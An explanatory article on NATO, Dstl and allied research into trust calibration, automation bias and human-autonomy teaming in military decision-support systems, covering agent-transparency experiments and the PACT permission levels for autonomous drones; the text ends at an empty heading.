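# Trust in AI-supported command systems: research by NATO, the UK's Dstl and allied defence laboratories

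## What do trust, reliance and teaming mean in a command system?

Trust in AI-supported command systems is a subject within human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. Researchers study when military staff rely on software that sorts information or recommends a plan, and whether they are right to do so. NATO research groups have worked on the question since the late 1980s, separately from the programmes of the US armed services. So have defence laboratories in allied countries, including the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which the British government set up in 2001. These groups and laboratories have published more concepts, workshop reports and study plans than measured results.

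Command and control, or C2, means the people, procedures and systems through which a commander understands a situation, decides, and directs forces. Above the level of a small unit, much of this is desk work by headquarters staff, who are divided into cells for intelligence, current operations, planning and supply. Each cell prepares part of what the commander needs to know. A decision-support system is software that filters information, assesses a situation or recommends an action, and leaves the decision to a person. Some of these systems apply rules written by engineers, for instance to calculate how long a column of vehicles needs on a given road. Others use machine learning, in which software derives patterns from data, and even their developers may struggle to explain a particular output.

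### A recommendation reaches the planning cell

Suppose a brigade's planning cell has until the next night to get several thousand soldiers across a river. The cell loads terrain, weather, unit positions and intelligence reports into a planning tool, which compares three courses of action (candidate plans) and ranks a crossing at the northern bridge first. A major in the cell reads the ranking, a colonel decides what goes into the briefing, and the brigade commander chooses a plan.

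Trust, in this scene, is in the major's mind. Most of the military literature uses the definition from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in the journal *Human Factors*. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. If the major could verify the whole comparison in five minutes, or if nothing depended on the crossing, the major would have little need for trust.

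Reliance is what the major then does with the ranking, which may be to accept, check or override it. Lee and See separate trust from reliance using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The major believes the tool has current data on the bridge, expects it to help, intends to put the northern crossing in the briefing, and does so. Any step may fail to lead to the next. Lee and See note that operators who trust a system may lack the time to engage it or find that the effort outweighs the benefit, and that workload and confidence in their own skill also affect the choice. A major with a low opinion of the tool may still pass on its ranking because the briefing starts in ten minutes and nobody has prepared anything else.

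Researchers cannot tell how much staff trust the software from a log of how often they accept its recommendations, or what staff will do with it from a questionnaire about trust. This matters when comparing studies, because some researchers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, which is an intention, while others define it as the state of vulnerability that results from having acted. Two studies that both report "trust" may therefore have measured different things, one how staff felt and the other what they did.

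Trustworthiness belongs to the tool. It covers whether the tool's recommendations are sound for crossings of this kind, whether its data are current, and whether a user can notice when it fails. None of that changes with the major's opinion. Rupert Barrett-Taylor and Maire Byrne, of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, draw the same line in a paper for a NATO meeting. Barrett-Taylor and Byrne, in *A Relational Approach to Trust-Building*, describe trustworthiness as a characteristic of whatever a person trusts, and they place much of the trust itself in the people around the object. Their example is a parachute. The jumper relies on the canopy, and does so because of trust in those who made, packed and maintained it. For the planning tool, the equivalents are the engineers who built it and the clerk who last updated the bridge data. (Some of the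 philosophers they cite would go further and reserve the word "trust" for relations between people, a dispute that still divides the field.)

### Trust that does not match performance

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how well it performs in the situation at hand. Suppose the tool's first choice proves sound in about seven of ten crossings like this one. If the major expects roughly that, the trust is well calibrated. Expecting ten would be over-trust, and expecting three would be under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust. A design that raises trust does harm when the software is poor, so high trust is not a goal in itself.

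Lee and See add a second measure, resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose the tool plans well in open country and badly in towns, and the major trusts it moderately in both. That trust may match the tool's average capability, but it is too low in open country and too high in towns. Lee and See also consider how specific trust is. An experienced user might accept the tool's marching times without checking them while doubting its estimate of how the enemy will react, which is far more useful than a single judgement of the whole tool.

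Over-trust leads to misuse, which researchers define as relying on automation where the assumptions behind it do not hold. For example, the tool ranks the northern crossing first using data two days old, the cell adopts the plan without checking, and the brigade arrives at a bridge that cannot carry its tanks. Lee and See give a civilian case. The navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

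Under-trust leads to disuse, in which people reject a capable system, as when operators in some paper mills refused automated controllers. In the brigade, the cell redoes the comparison by hand. That takes four hours, so the subordinate battalions get their orders four hours late and have that much less daylight to prepare. Or the cell rejects the northern crossing, which was the best plan available. Rejecting a good plan is a loss that is hard to see because it produces no accident report, which may be one reason why most well-known examples of misplaced trust are accidents.

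Automation bias, a narrower idea than over-trust, is the tendency to accept automated output and neglect evidence that contradicts it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, a human factors conference paper, defines it almost identically. The term applies only if the contradicting evidence was available. Suppose a patrol reported that morning that the northern bridge was down, and the major left the report unread while working on the briefing. The cell has then shown automation bias, whereas without such a report it was just working from a bad tool. Over-trust is an obvious cause, but fatigue and time pressure could plausibly produce the same neglect in an officer who has a low opinion of the software.

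### Why a headquarters is hard to study

The simplest laboratory set-up for this research has one operator at one console. The system marks an object on the screen as hostile, the operator agrees or disagrees, and the experimenter, who placed the object there, knows whether the system is right. A few hundred repetitions are enough to measure the system's reliability and the operator's acceptance rate, and to give a fair idea of whether acceptance follows reliability, but hardly any of this carries over to a brigade.

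Advice in a headquarters passes through several people. A major may add a caveat to a software tool's proposal that the bridge data are two days old, and a colonel with one slide for the whole plan may leave it out. The commander then sees an arrow across a river and may not know that software proposed it. Because the commander may trust the colonel and have no opinion about the tool, a researcher has to decide whose trust to measure. Lee and See allow for this by including organisational structure, reputation and gossip among the influences on trust, so an officer may form a view of a system from colleagues before using it. They also note that trust tends to matter less in stable hierarchies that run on procedure, where people follow rules instead. Trust may still matter in a headquarters, despite its many procedures, because the opponent is trying to create situations they do not cover.

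Margarita Konaev, Husanjot Chahal and Tina Huang of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, warn in *Trusted Partners* (2021) that commanders from some allied countries may be more reluctant than others to use AI-enabled systems, which could hamper joint operations. Their evidence is thin, and none of it concerns officers. They cite a civilian survey in which 70 per cent of respondents in China and 25 per cent in the United States said that they trusted AI, and also mention earlier research on attitudes to robots in which Americans were the most positive group.

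Feedback also comes late. The console operator can learn within seconds whether the object was hostile, but the planning cell learns the outcome the next night, if at all, and by then the weather, the enemy and probably the plan have changed. People adjust their trust through experience with a system, and a staff officer may see only a handful of outcomes in a year of exercises.

The most serious problem for researchers is that nobody may know the right answer. The brigade carries out only one of the three plans, so nobody learns how the other two would have turned out. If the northern crossing succeeds, the tool may have been right, or the enemy may have pulled back for unrelated reasons. Calibration compares trust with performance, so researchers cannot measure it without a standard of performance. They can plant a flaw in one plan, which gives them a correct answer but makes the scenario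 somewhat less realistic, or they can ask experienced officers to grade the plans, which makes the standard a matter of expert judgement. Results from the two methods deserve different weight.

### Teaming

NATO researchers usually call the designs they want human-autonomy teaming (HAT), in which people and partly autonomous systems share tasks and adjust to each other. British documents prefer the term human-machine teaming for the same idea. The usage is not strict, and a current NATO group has the British term in its title. The Belgian Royal Military Academy's page *HFM-SCI-430 on Multi-domain Human-machine teaming across distributed military networks* lists a member of the group since November 2025.

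Besides delivering a ranking, a teaming version of the planning tool would let the major rule out the northern bridge and get a new comparison at once. It could also flag that its bridge data were two days old and leave that part of the assessment to the cell. The researchers call this teaming because each side's work changes in response to the other's.

The word "team" expresses an ambition. Konaev and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the US military wanted intelligent machines to be trusted partners to their operators, and judged that the systems of the day were still largely tools. Software has since become far more capable, but the distinction between a tool and a teammate still holds, because a planning tool has no stake in the operation and someone in the headquarters still has to answer for the plan. People over-trust a system more easily when it is described as a colleague.

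### How NATO and its members organise the research

NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) is the alliance's research body, and it works mostly by bringing national researchers together. It took its present form when NATO merged its Research and Technology Organization (RTO) with an undersea research centre, following a decision at the 2010 Lisbon summit, according to NATO's *Science and Technology Organization* (2023) page. It descends from AGARD, an aerospace advisory group the allies set up in 1952, which is why older reports carry the initials AGARD or RTO. A board of senior national defence science officials governs the STO under NATO's Chief Scientist. An office near Paris supports the joint programme, and a centre at La Spezia in Italy does maritime research in-house.

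Committees of national representatives and scientists, most of them called panels, run the joint programme. Research on trust falls mainly to the Human Factors and Medicine (HFM) Panel, which also covers many other subjects. The Turkish Ministry of National Defence has circulated a list that includes a group on human-swarm interaction alongside others on blood products, cold-weather casualty care and military nutrition.

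A panel sets a research programme at two meetings a year and runs no experiments itself. Under the rules in NATO STO's *Collaborative Programme of Work 2024* (2024), an idea needs the support of at least four nations and the panel's unanimous endorsement. A full project then goes to the board, which approves it if nobody objects within two weeks. If the panel doubts an idea's merit or feasibility, it can first set up an exploratory team to run a small pilot study. The unanimity rule probably favours broad topics over contentious ones, though this is hard to check because the STO does not publish failed proposals.

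The activities that follow differ in what they leave behind:

- A research task group brings together national experts for up to three years to work on one problem. It can include a technology demonstration or a field trial, and it typically ends in a technical report. An HFM task group wrote the STO's January 2026 report on meaningful human control, the requirement that people can influence an AI-based system through timely, informed choices and can answer for its effects, according to GovCon Exec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*.
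- A research workshop gathers specialists for an intensive exchange on a narrow topic and publishes proceedings.
- A research symposium is a larger conference, with keynote talks, papers and posters, and also results in a publication.

Publication by the STO is therefore a poor guide to the strength of a document's evidence. The parachute argument appeared in NATO proceedings, in a paper that reasons from earlier literature, but the same series also publishes laboratory results. The codes help a little, since "MP" marks meeting proceedings, "TR" marks a technical report, and a label such as HFM-SCI-430 identifies an activity that the HFM Panel shares with the panel for systems concepts and integration.

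Because nations finance the programme directly and contribute their own people and facilities, the experiments in a task group's report usually come from its members' home laboratories. Each laboratory uses its own tasks and participants, and often its own trust questionnaire, so a group that wants to pool the results has to reconcile them afterwards. Some of the work is also kept from the public. VTÚ's *Navrhy novych aktivit NATO STO podzim 2024* (2024), a Czech military research institute's list of proposed activities, includes a key of classification markings ranging from public release to NATO Secret.

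The programme grew from nearly 400 activities in 2024 to about 460 by the summer of 2026, according to NATO STO's *Vacancy notification Staff Officer Capability Coordination Group (Air) 2026* (2026). The advertised post belongs to a new set of groups, one for each military domain, whose task is to pass research results to equipment developers and bring the developers' needs back to the researchers. The French general Patrick Aufort took over as director of the Paris office on 1 July 2026, during this restructuring, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *New chief at NATO's research organisation STO*.

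Dstl, one of the national suppliers, is an executive agency of the UK Ministry of Defence that carries out research and commissions it from companies and universities. Among its counterparts, Defence Research and Development Canada and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment are government bodies, while the Dutch organisation TNO is an independent institute for applied research with a large defence branch. Australia, which is outside NATO, has a similar body, the Defence Science and Technology Group. All of them answer first to their own governments, and they publish under their own names as well as through NATO.

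## How did NATO's human factors panels come to study trust, and how strong was their evidence?

NATO's interest in trust began with software designed to help fighter pilots. In the 1980s the pilot of a single-seat fighter had to fly, navigate, watch for threats and manage weapons, often at once, and several governments paid engineers to build software that could take over part of the thinking. DARPA, the US defence research agency, started the best-known programme, Pilot's Associate, in 1986. Its contractors built cooperating expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from specialists) that assessed the situation outside, tracked faults in the aircraft and proposed tactics. France had a comparable project, the Copilote Électronique, and German researchers flew a cockpit assistant called CASSY with professional pilots in 1994.

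Older cockpit automation was easier to check. An autopilot holds a height the pilot has chosen, and the altimeter shows whether it is doing so. When a system proposes a turn away from a missile, the pilot has no instrument to confirm that the turn is right and cannot work it out independently in the few seconds available.

### The human-electronic crew

The German, British and US air forces took up this problem in four workshops on what they called the human-electronic crew, treating the software as a second crew member. The first, titled "Can They Work Together?", met at Ingolstadt in Bavaria in 1988, and the second was held there in 1990. The third, at Cambridge in 1994, was titled "Can We Trust the Team?" The last met at Kreuth, also in Bavaria, in 1997. The workshops added the question of what a pilot needs to know about a piece of software before acting on its advice, which the later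 NATO groups took up.

The workshops were poorly placed to answer this question because most of the systems were still prototypes and there was little operational experience to draw on. Much of the discussion concerned what a good electronic crew member should be like. Measured results on trust existed by then, but they came mainly from civilian laboratories. In *Trust in Automation. Part II* (1996), Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray had volunteers run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant whose pump sometimes misbehaved. The volunteers used the automatic control more, and monitored it less, when they trusted it. Any sign that the pump was working badly lowered their trust, even when the fault made no difference to the plant's output. The experiment was careful, but it had people run the same process repeatedly while Muir and Moray varied the pump's quality at will, which nobody could do with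 an air battle.

In April 1998 NATO's newly formed HFM Panel held a symposium in Edinburgh on collaborative crew performance in complex operational systems. The subject had grown from one pilot with one assistant to crews whose members, some of them machines, depend on one another's information. Such crews are more like a headquarters, where the person who acts on the software's recommendation is seldom the person who received it.

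### One operator, several vehicles

Uninhabited aircraft and ground vehicles changed the problem again, because the operator no longer sat in the machine and knew only what its sensors and data link sent back. NATO formed task group 017 with seven countries (Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States), and it worked on this from 2002 to 2005. Its starting topics included how to divide tasks between people and machines, how flexible the level of automation should be, and how many vehicles one operator could handle. An early symposium in Leiden settled the five issues around which the group organised its final report. The report, published in 2007, reviewed existing research on uninhabited vehicles across many military uses, so its evidence was only as strong as the studies it gathered.

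Task group 170, which ran from 2007 to 2012, concentrated on supervisory control, in which an operator oversees largely automated vehicles and steps in when something unexpected happens. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the group's report, Draper and van Breda (2012) write that vehicles would soon be able to make some decisions without the operator's input and outside the plan loaded before the mission. The operator would then have to judge quickly whether each decision was appropriate and how it affected the rest of the mission, perhaps for several vehicles at once.

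This is the problem of trust calibration, although neither the chapter nor the titles of the group's 15 demonstrations use the word "trust". The group instead used the terms workload, situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you and what is likely to happen next) and levels of autonomy. A search of NATO's reports for "trust" will therefore miss some relevant work. Several topics on group 017's list, among them the ratio of operators to vehicles and the flexible level of automation, reappear almost word for word on group 170's list, so the earlier review had evidently not settled them.

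The HFM Panel also gave Group 170 an unusual instruction to collaborate more closely and hold realistic technology demonstrations, with, in the chapter's words, "more demonstrations versus discussions of research papers". The group had no money of its own for this. Its members kept their national research agendas, and their schedules and the restrictions on sharing work across borders made collaboration harder, so they built the programme from demonstrations that their countries were going to run anyway.

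The 15 demonstrations came from eight countries. The United States supplied four, Canada three, France and Sweden two each, and Germany, the Netherlands, Portugal and the United Kingdom one each. The country that owned each demonstration stated on a form how much outside involvement it wanted in planning, execution and analysis, and the other countries then stated their interest on the same form. Involvement could range from none, through exchanging information and attending, to designing similar demonstrations so that their results could be combined, and finally to pooling resources in a joint demonstration. The Netherlands and the United States ran the only joint demonstration.

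The members met about every six months for three years, usually around a demonstration by the host country. Many of these were live tests with real vehicles in the air, on the ground or on water. After each one, the members questioned the researchers and argued over the design. This was a good way to find out whether an interface worked outside the laboratory and where it failed, but a weak way to find out whether operators relied on a system when they should. Testing that requires many decisions, a known right answer for each, and a comparison with another design. Judging by the titles, only one of the 15 was a direct comparison. In it, Dutch researchers compared two ways of listening for targets through a remote vehicle, using either three-dimensional sound that followed the operator's head movements or a directional microphone steered by joystick. The experimental design was sound, but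 it tested hearing and control and had little to do with trust in advice.

The group ended with a workshop in Prague in May 2012, whose proceedings appeared that December as NATO's *Supervisory Control of Multiple Uninhabited Systems* (2012). Draper and van Breda describe a technology forum with posters, videos and simulations of the demonstrations, and discussion of lessons learned. Such lessons are expert judgement and may well be right, since the people drawing them had watched real equipment fail, but a later reader cannot check them by recalculation.

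In the chapter, Draper and van Breda also justify this approach, arguing that design guidelines have most effect if researchers produce them before NATO countries design and buy highly autonomous vehicles on a large scale. That is sensible, but guidelines written before the systems exist have to rest on analogies, prototypes and opinion. Every group in this line of research has worked under the same pressure, which probably explains more of the weakness in the evidence than any lack of rigour.

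### Trust becomes the stated aim

Task group 247, on human-autonomy teaming, ran from 2014 to 2018 and brought the term "trust" back into the panels' work. It studied how a system and its user could adjust the division of work between them during a task, and what information they had to exchange to do this well. Some of the clearest statements of the idea came from NASA's Ames Research Center, a civilian laboratory in California. A technical update it gave the group, *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, proposed automation that communicates in terms of goals and shows the reasoning behind its recommendations. This was meant to raise trust where it was appropriate and lower it elsewhere, so that people could focus their supervision on the functions that needed it.

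That is calibration as Lee and See defined it, and it is a better aim than the "more trust" still promised in some project descriptions. But it is a prediction, and showing users the system's reasoning could instead raise their trust in every case, including when the reasoning is wrong but reads well.

NASA then built the idea into a system it could test. Its chapter in the group's report, *Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task*, covers the work of following flights from a ground station. The researchers took an automated system that recommends flight plans and added features based on three principles: two-way communication, transparency, and an interface that the operator directs. The stated purpose was to evaluate the principles as well as demonstrate them, which sets the study apart from most of group 170's work. The task is also closer to staff work than to steering a vehicle,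 since the system recommends and a person decides. The study is limited because it dealt mainly with a single planning tool in civil aviation, where no opponent is trying to mislead the software. The features from the three principles also operated together, so an improvement can't be attributed to any one of them.

### The Southsea symposium

In October 2018, as group 247 was finishing, the HFM Panel held a symposium on human-autonomy teaming, numbered HFM-300, in Southsea, England. More than 160 people attended. NATO panels ask an expert to attend such meetings and write an appraisal, called a technical evaluation report. Robert Taylor's report on the Southsea symposium includes marks for the quality of the research, which is rare in this field.

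Assessors rated 21 papers for technical quality on a seven-point scale. The mean was 4.95, almost one point above the midpoint, and scores ranged from 3.33 to 6.00. The session on legal and ethical questions received the lowest marks.

If assessors gave whole numbers, the score of 3.33 was probably the average of three marks adding up to ten, which suggests that about three people marked each paper. With so few, one assessor giving a 4 instead of a 5 lowers a paper's score by a third of a point. The gap between the best and worst papers is too large to explain this way, but a gap of a few tenths between two papers means very little. The averages also don't show whether the assessors agreed with one another.

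Taylor also reports that the assessors leaned towards supporting the research. This is unsurprising in a small field, but it makes 4.95 more likely to be too high than too low. The order of the papers still holds if the assessors were equally generous to everyone, but it is suspect if they favoured work that resembled their own. In that case, the legal and ethical papers would be the most likely to have been ranked too low.

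The subject matter of the papers in that session is another reason not to treat their low marks as proof of bad work. A paper about who is responsible for an unlawful attack has no participants or error rate, so an assessor looking for method and data will find little to reward. Some claims in such papers can be tested, though. One is that a person who must approve each attack will catch the software's mistakes, which research on automation bias gives reason to doubt. A legal argument that depends on this claim needs behavioural evidence to support it.

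Taylor's main complaint about the sessions as a whole was that speakers argued for human-autonomy teaming, and for designs that would bring it about, more than they presented objective measurements showing that it improved anything.

Suppose a laboratory proposes that a planning tool should display how confident it is in each recommendation. The laboratory could argue from psychology that users need to know when to be careful, or it could build the display, show that it works, and collect the opinions of officers who have tried it. Stronger evidence would come from measuring the display's effect on reliance. To do that, the laboratory would give some officers the tool with the display and others the tool without it, plant errors in some of the recommendations, and count how many errors each group accepts and how many sound recommendations each rejects.

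Opinions gathered at a demonstration can mislead. People usually demonstrate software when it is working, and officers who watch it work will tend to trust it more. If the tool is unreliable, that added trust is the beginning of over-trust, and a demonstration without failures cannot show whether the tool is reliable. This problem applies to much of group 170's work as well as to Southsea.

Only some of the Southsea papers reported experiments with operators. Jurriaan van Diggelen and colleagues, from the Dutch institute TNO, presented a software architecture for adding social functions to teams of people and machines, along with a proof-of-concept prototype. Their work shows that such a system can be built, but does not test whether it improves team performance. Most of the legal and ethical papers argued from principles. The experimental findings deserve more weight, within the limits of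 their tasks and samples.

Taylor's complaint is also an expert judgement, made by one evaluator at one meeting. It is more persuasive than the ratings because it concerns whether a concept works, which is what a commander would want to know. A paper can receive a 6 for a clear and original concept without any evidence that it works.

### Has later work answered the complaint?

The NATO publications of 2025 and 2026 suggest that the researchers have mostly moved on to related questions. The STO's largest recent report in this area, from January 2026, is on meaningful human control. That subject is arguably more useful than trust to lawyers and commanders, but the report sets out conditions for control and does not supply the comparisons that Taylor found missing. Barrett-Taylor and Byrne's paper on trust as a relation between people argues a case, as some of the Southsea papers did.

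It is too early to judge the current joint group on human-machine teaming, HFM-SCI-430. Its subject, teaming across distributed networks, is promising because each recommendation passes through many people, but it is harder to study than anything the earlier groups attempted.

Part of the explanation is that an STO task group cannot commission an experiment and depends on what its members' home laboratories are already doing. Group 170 tried harder than most to overcome this limit, using forms and a graded scale of cooperation, but only one of its 15 demonstrations was joint. A controlled study with the same protocol, planted errors and measure of trust in several countries would need more agreement than a joint demonstration. The growth of the STO's programme does not make such agreement easier for any single group.

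The measured results on trust come mostly from the national laboratories, while NATO's contribution has been to agree on the questions and the vocabulary. Without a shared distinction between trust and reliance, a British result could not be compared with a Dutch one. But when a NATO report recommends a design because it will produce appropriate trust, the recommendation is only a proposal unless a national experiment supports it.

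## Which designs did NATO's groups propose to keep trust in line with reliability?

Task group 247 collected five such designs in its final report, from the US Army, NASA, the US Navy, the US Air Force and, for the United Kingdom, Dstl working with the defence company QinetiQ. All five aim to match people's reliance on software to how reliable it is. Some show the user more about a recommendation, and others settle beforehand what the software may do without approval. The evidence for them is uneven, partly because some researchers measured trust ratings, others workload and others reliance.

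### Agent transparency

The US Army's contribution, by Jessie Chen and colleagues, concerns what an agent should show its user. An agent here is software that pursues a goal with some independence, such as a route planner that replans when a road closes. Chen's model, Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT), sorts the information into three levels. They match the three stages of situation awareness: perceiving, understanding and anticipating. Applied to the brigade's river crossing, the levels would look like this:

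- Level 1 is the agent's goal, current state and proposed action. The planning tool shows the northern bridge, the order in which the battalions cross and the planned times.
- Level 2 is the reasoning. The tool shows that it prefers the northern bridge because the approach road is hidden from the far bank, and that it assumes the bridge can carry tanks.
- Level 3 is what the agent expects to happen, with the uncertainty. The tool predicts the first tanks across by four in the morning, and a long delay if the bridge needs strengthening.

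A major who sees only level 1 has to accept or reject the plan based on a general opinion of the tool. Level 2 shows that the recommendation depends on the strength of the bridge, and the major may know that a patrol found it damaged that morning. The major can then reject this plan without losing trust in the whole tool, which should improve what Lee and See call resolution.

Joseph Mercado, Chen and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2016. About thirty volunteers directed a mixed group of simulated uncrewed vehicles through a series of missions. For each mission an agent offered a preferred plan and a second choice. Every participant used three displays, which showed level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, and all three levels. Under each display the preferred plan was wrong in three missions out of eight, because the agent had not taken into account information the participant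 had, such as the commander's intent. The researchers could therefore count how often participants accepted bad plans and how often they refused good ones. Participants chose better when the display showed more, and neither their workload nor their response time rose.

Trust ratings also rose, but this is harder to interpret. The agent was right in five of eight missions under every display, so the rise did not reflect greater reliability. If participants had started out too suspicious, the extra trust brought their trust level closer to the agent's actual reliability, and otherwise it made them trust the agent too much. The evidence for better calibration therefore comes from their choices rather than their ratings.

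In a second Army experiment, by Julia Wright, Chen and colleagues, participants guided a convoy of three vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader suggested changes of route, about a third of them wrong. One group saw only the suggestions, a second also saw the reasons for them, and a third saw the reasons and further detail, including the age of the information. Giving the reasons made participants less likely to accept wrong suggestions, but adding the further detail cancelled the benefit. The researchers attributed this to ambiguity, since a report of fog from some hours ago could mean that the fog has lifted or that nobody has looked since. If the planning tool showed the age of its bridge data, it would also need to state plainly what that age implies.

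Adella Bhaskara reviewed studies of agent transparency for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables*. The review covers effects on performance, response time, situation awareness, perceived usability and workload, and treats transparency as a possible way to improve trust and appropriate reliance.

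In one later experiment on managing uncrewed vehicles, users could choose how much information the display showed. They used the automation no better than people with a fixed display, and they did not ask for more information when a decision carried more risk. Staff may therefore not check more carefully when the stakes are high. In the same experiment, raising a fixed display from low to high transparency made decisions faster but no more accurate. When the researchers pooled this result with their earlier work on the same task, higher transparency improved accuracy, shortened decisions, lowered perceived workload and raised trust. Transparency probably does improve reliance, but the effect is small enough for a single experiment to miss.

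### Two-way communication

In the original SAT model, information flows from the agent to the person. Chen and colleagues' revision, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), argues that as agents turn from tools into teammates, transparency needs to go both ways, so the agent would also need some information about the person's goals, reasoning and expectations. This extension is theoretical and goes beyond what the displays in the Army experiments provided.

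NASA built a simpler version of the exchange into its flight-following system. When an aircraft has to divert, for example because a passenger falls ill, the software ranks the possible airports and shows the factors behind each ranking, such as weather, distance and medical care. A dispatcher who thinks medical care should count for more can increase its weight, and the software then ranks the airports again and shows how much the order changed. The recommendation is robust if the same airport stays on top whatever weights the dispatcher tries, but it is worth a closer look if a small adjustment moves that airport down.

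NASA compared the ground station with and without these features. Participants preferred the version with them and reported that it helped them keep up with operationally important matters and reduced the work needed. These opinions don't show whether trust matched reliability, because a dispatcher could hold them and still accept every bad diversion the software proposed. NASA's update to the group, *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, listed a reusable software agent, due in October 2017, and general design patterns among the project's goals. These were meant to let other developers build in the same features, which would not by itself test whether the features kept trust in line with reliability.

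One risk of adjustable weights is that a planner who already favours the southern crossing can change them until the software recommends it, and then brief the colonel that the tool supports the plan. The colonel cannot distinguish that result from an independent recommendation unless the briefing shows what the planner changed.

### Task lists, plan monitors and plays

The US Navy designed tools to manage the operator's attention. Its task manager gathers incoming work (a request in a chat window, a new sensor contact, a vehicle running short of fuel) into one ordered list. A prior agreement sets which kinds of item the operator and the software each handle, so the software may take routine ones by itself. A plan monitor compares events with the plan and alerts the operator to gaps, such as a vehicle that will arrive ten minutes too late to relieve another.

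Both tools should reduce workload, but they also give operators something new to trust. An operator who used to check every vehicle now waits for the monitor to raise an alert. When no alert appears, the operator can't tell from the screen whether the plan is going well or the monitor has missed a problem. A more sensitive monitor catches more problems but raises more false alarms, and people who get many false alarms start to ignore the real ones. The Navy's design therefore needs a test of how operators behave when the monitor fails. A drop in workload is welcome, but it would also occur if operators had stopped checking.

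The US Air Force's part, on planning and controlling several vehicles, uses plays, a term from American football. The operator calls a named play, for instance to search a stretch of road. The software picks suitable vehicles and routes, and the operator accepts the plan or edits it in as much detail as the situation needs. An earlier American experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues (2005) gives the idea some support. Volunteers ran teams of simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, and they did better when they could switch between automated plays and manual control than when they were limited to one. The experiment measured performance in a game, so it is little evidence of whether players trusted the plays to the right degree.

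### Adaptable autonomy and policy management

The British design is based on permissions. It descends from Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT), a scheme that researchers at the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency developed around the turn of the century for an experimental fighter cockpit. That agency was split into Dstl and QinetiQ, which is why the two still work so closely. PACT condenses a ten-step scale of automation from 1978 into six levels, with names that resemble the terms armies use for artillery support.

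| Level | Name | What the computer may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commanded | Nothing; the pilot does the task |
| 1 | At call | Give advice when the pilot asks |
| 2 | Advisory | Offer advice without being asked |
| 3 | In support | Suggest options and propose one of them |
| 4 | Direct support | Carry out its choice if the pilot approves (4a), or unless the pilot objects (4b) |
| 5 | Automatic | Act and inform the pilot (5a), or simply act (5b) |

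The pilot sets a level for each task before the flight. Releasing chaff against a missile might be set to level 5, and choosing a target to level 1. This lets the pilot match trust to each task, which a single switch between manual and automatic cannot do. The pilot can also change the levels during the flight, which makes the autonomy adaptable. In an adaptive system, the software changes them itself, perhaps because it detects that the pilot is overloaded.

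Policy management extends the idea from one cockpit to an operation. A policy attaches conditions to each permission: where it applies, until when, and what happens if nobody answers. Suppose the brigade has six drones watching the river and one operator for all of them. If each drone asks for a decision five times an hour, the operator gets thirty requests, and at 45 seconds each they take up more than 22 minutes of every hour. On the evening before the crossing the planning cell therefore agrees the following:

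- Drones may change route or swap places to save battery, and report it afterwards (level 5a).
- A drone may leave its post to inspect a new contact unless the operator objects within 60 seconds (level 4b).
- A drone may leave the agreed area only with the operator's approval (level 4a).
- The software may suggest that something is a target, and a person decides (level 2).

If two-thirds of the requests fall under the permission for routes and batteries, the operator's load drops to seven and a half minutes an hour. At ten past two, the drone over the northern bridge runs low and a reserve replaces it without taking any of the operator's time. Fifteen minutes later, the replacement detects vehicles two kilometres to the west and proposes to go and look. The operator is on the radio and doesn't respond within sixty seconds, so the drone leaves. While it is away for ten minutes, enemy engineers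 mine the bridge.

No part of the system malfunctioned. The drone left the northern bridge because the cell had decided the evening before to count silence as consent. Under level 4a it would have stayed and seen the mining, but the vehicles would have gone uninspected until the operator was free, and they might have been a tank company heading for the crossing. A better policy would have barred any drone from leaving the bridge after midnight without approval. It would also have treated a lost radio link as a refusal, because jamming causes silence, which level 4b counts as consent. An opponent who works out the rule can also park a decoy to the west to draw the drone away.

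In this example, the operator no longer has to judge each proposal in a few seconds. Instead, the cell has to judge in advance, task by task, how far the software can be trusted to act alone. The cell has more time and can ask the engineers how often the contact detector is wrong, but it has to judge without knowing what will happen that night.

PACT is a way of writing down permissions, so an experiment cannot prove it right or wrong. Operators with policies will almost certainly face fewer interruptions, because the policies are designed to remove them. A test with planted errors would be needed to show whether these operators also rely on the software more appropriately. The capture-the-flag results support adaptable control in general, but the players chose between plays and manual control and set no permissions beforehand.

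The British work has continued with HATAS, a programme that QinetiQ says it leads with Dstl. The plan is to put service personnel and Dstl scientists in the loop across a range of operational settings. QinetiQ calls human-machine teaming with adaptable autonomy the "current destination" and keeps the term human-autonomy teaming for a later generation of much more adaptive systems. On its page, the company describes plans but reports no results.

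### Three missions

To see where the designs would help, task group 247 worked through three missions: surveillance, base protection, and support to troops in contact (soldiers under fire). Its conclusions about usefulness were expert judgements by people from the laboratories that had built the tools. Nobody ran the missions with and without each design. The exercise is still useful because the missions differ in how long a person has to consider what the software proposes, which matters for trust.

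Surveillance is mostly slow, so an operator watching a road for hours has time to read a level 2 explanation and ask for another plan. Attention drifts during long stretches without events, so plan monitoring looks like the best fit. The main risk seems to be that operators become complacent about the monitor.

Protecting a base involves routine patrols and sudden alarms, often several at once. Plays, task lists and policies suit this work because the ground is familiar and staff can rehearse the responses. A base commander can decide which gates matter most and expect those priorities to hold for months.

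When troops are in contact with the enemy, the person asking for help may have seconds, and a mistake can kill soldiers or civilians. A detailed explanation is hardest to use in this mission, and a wrong recommendation does the most damage. Permissions agreed in advance take no time to read, but friendly troops' positions change by the minute, so the cell will have foreseen less of what happens.

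### The cost of an explanation

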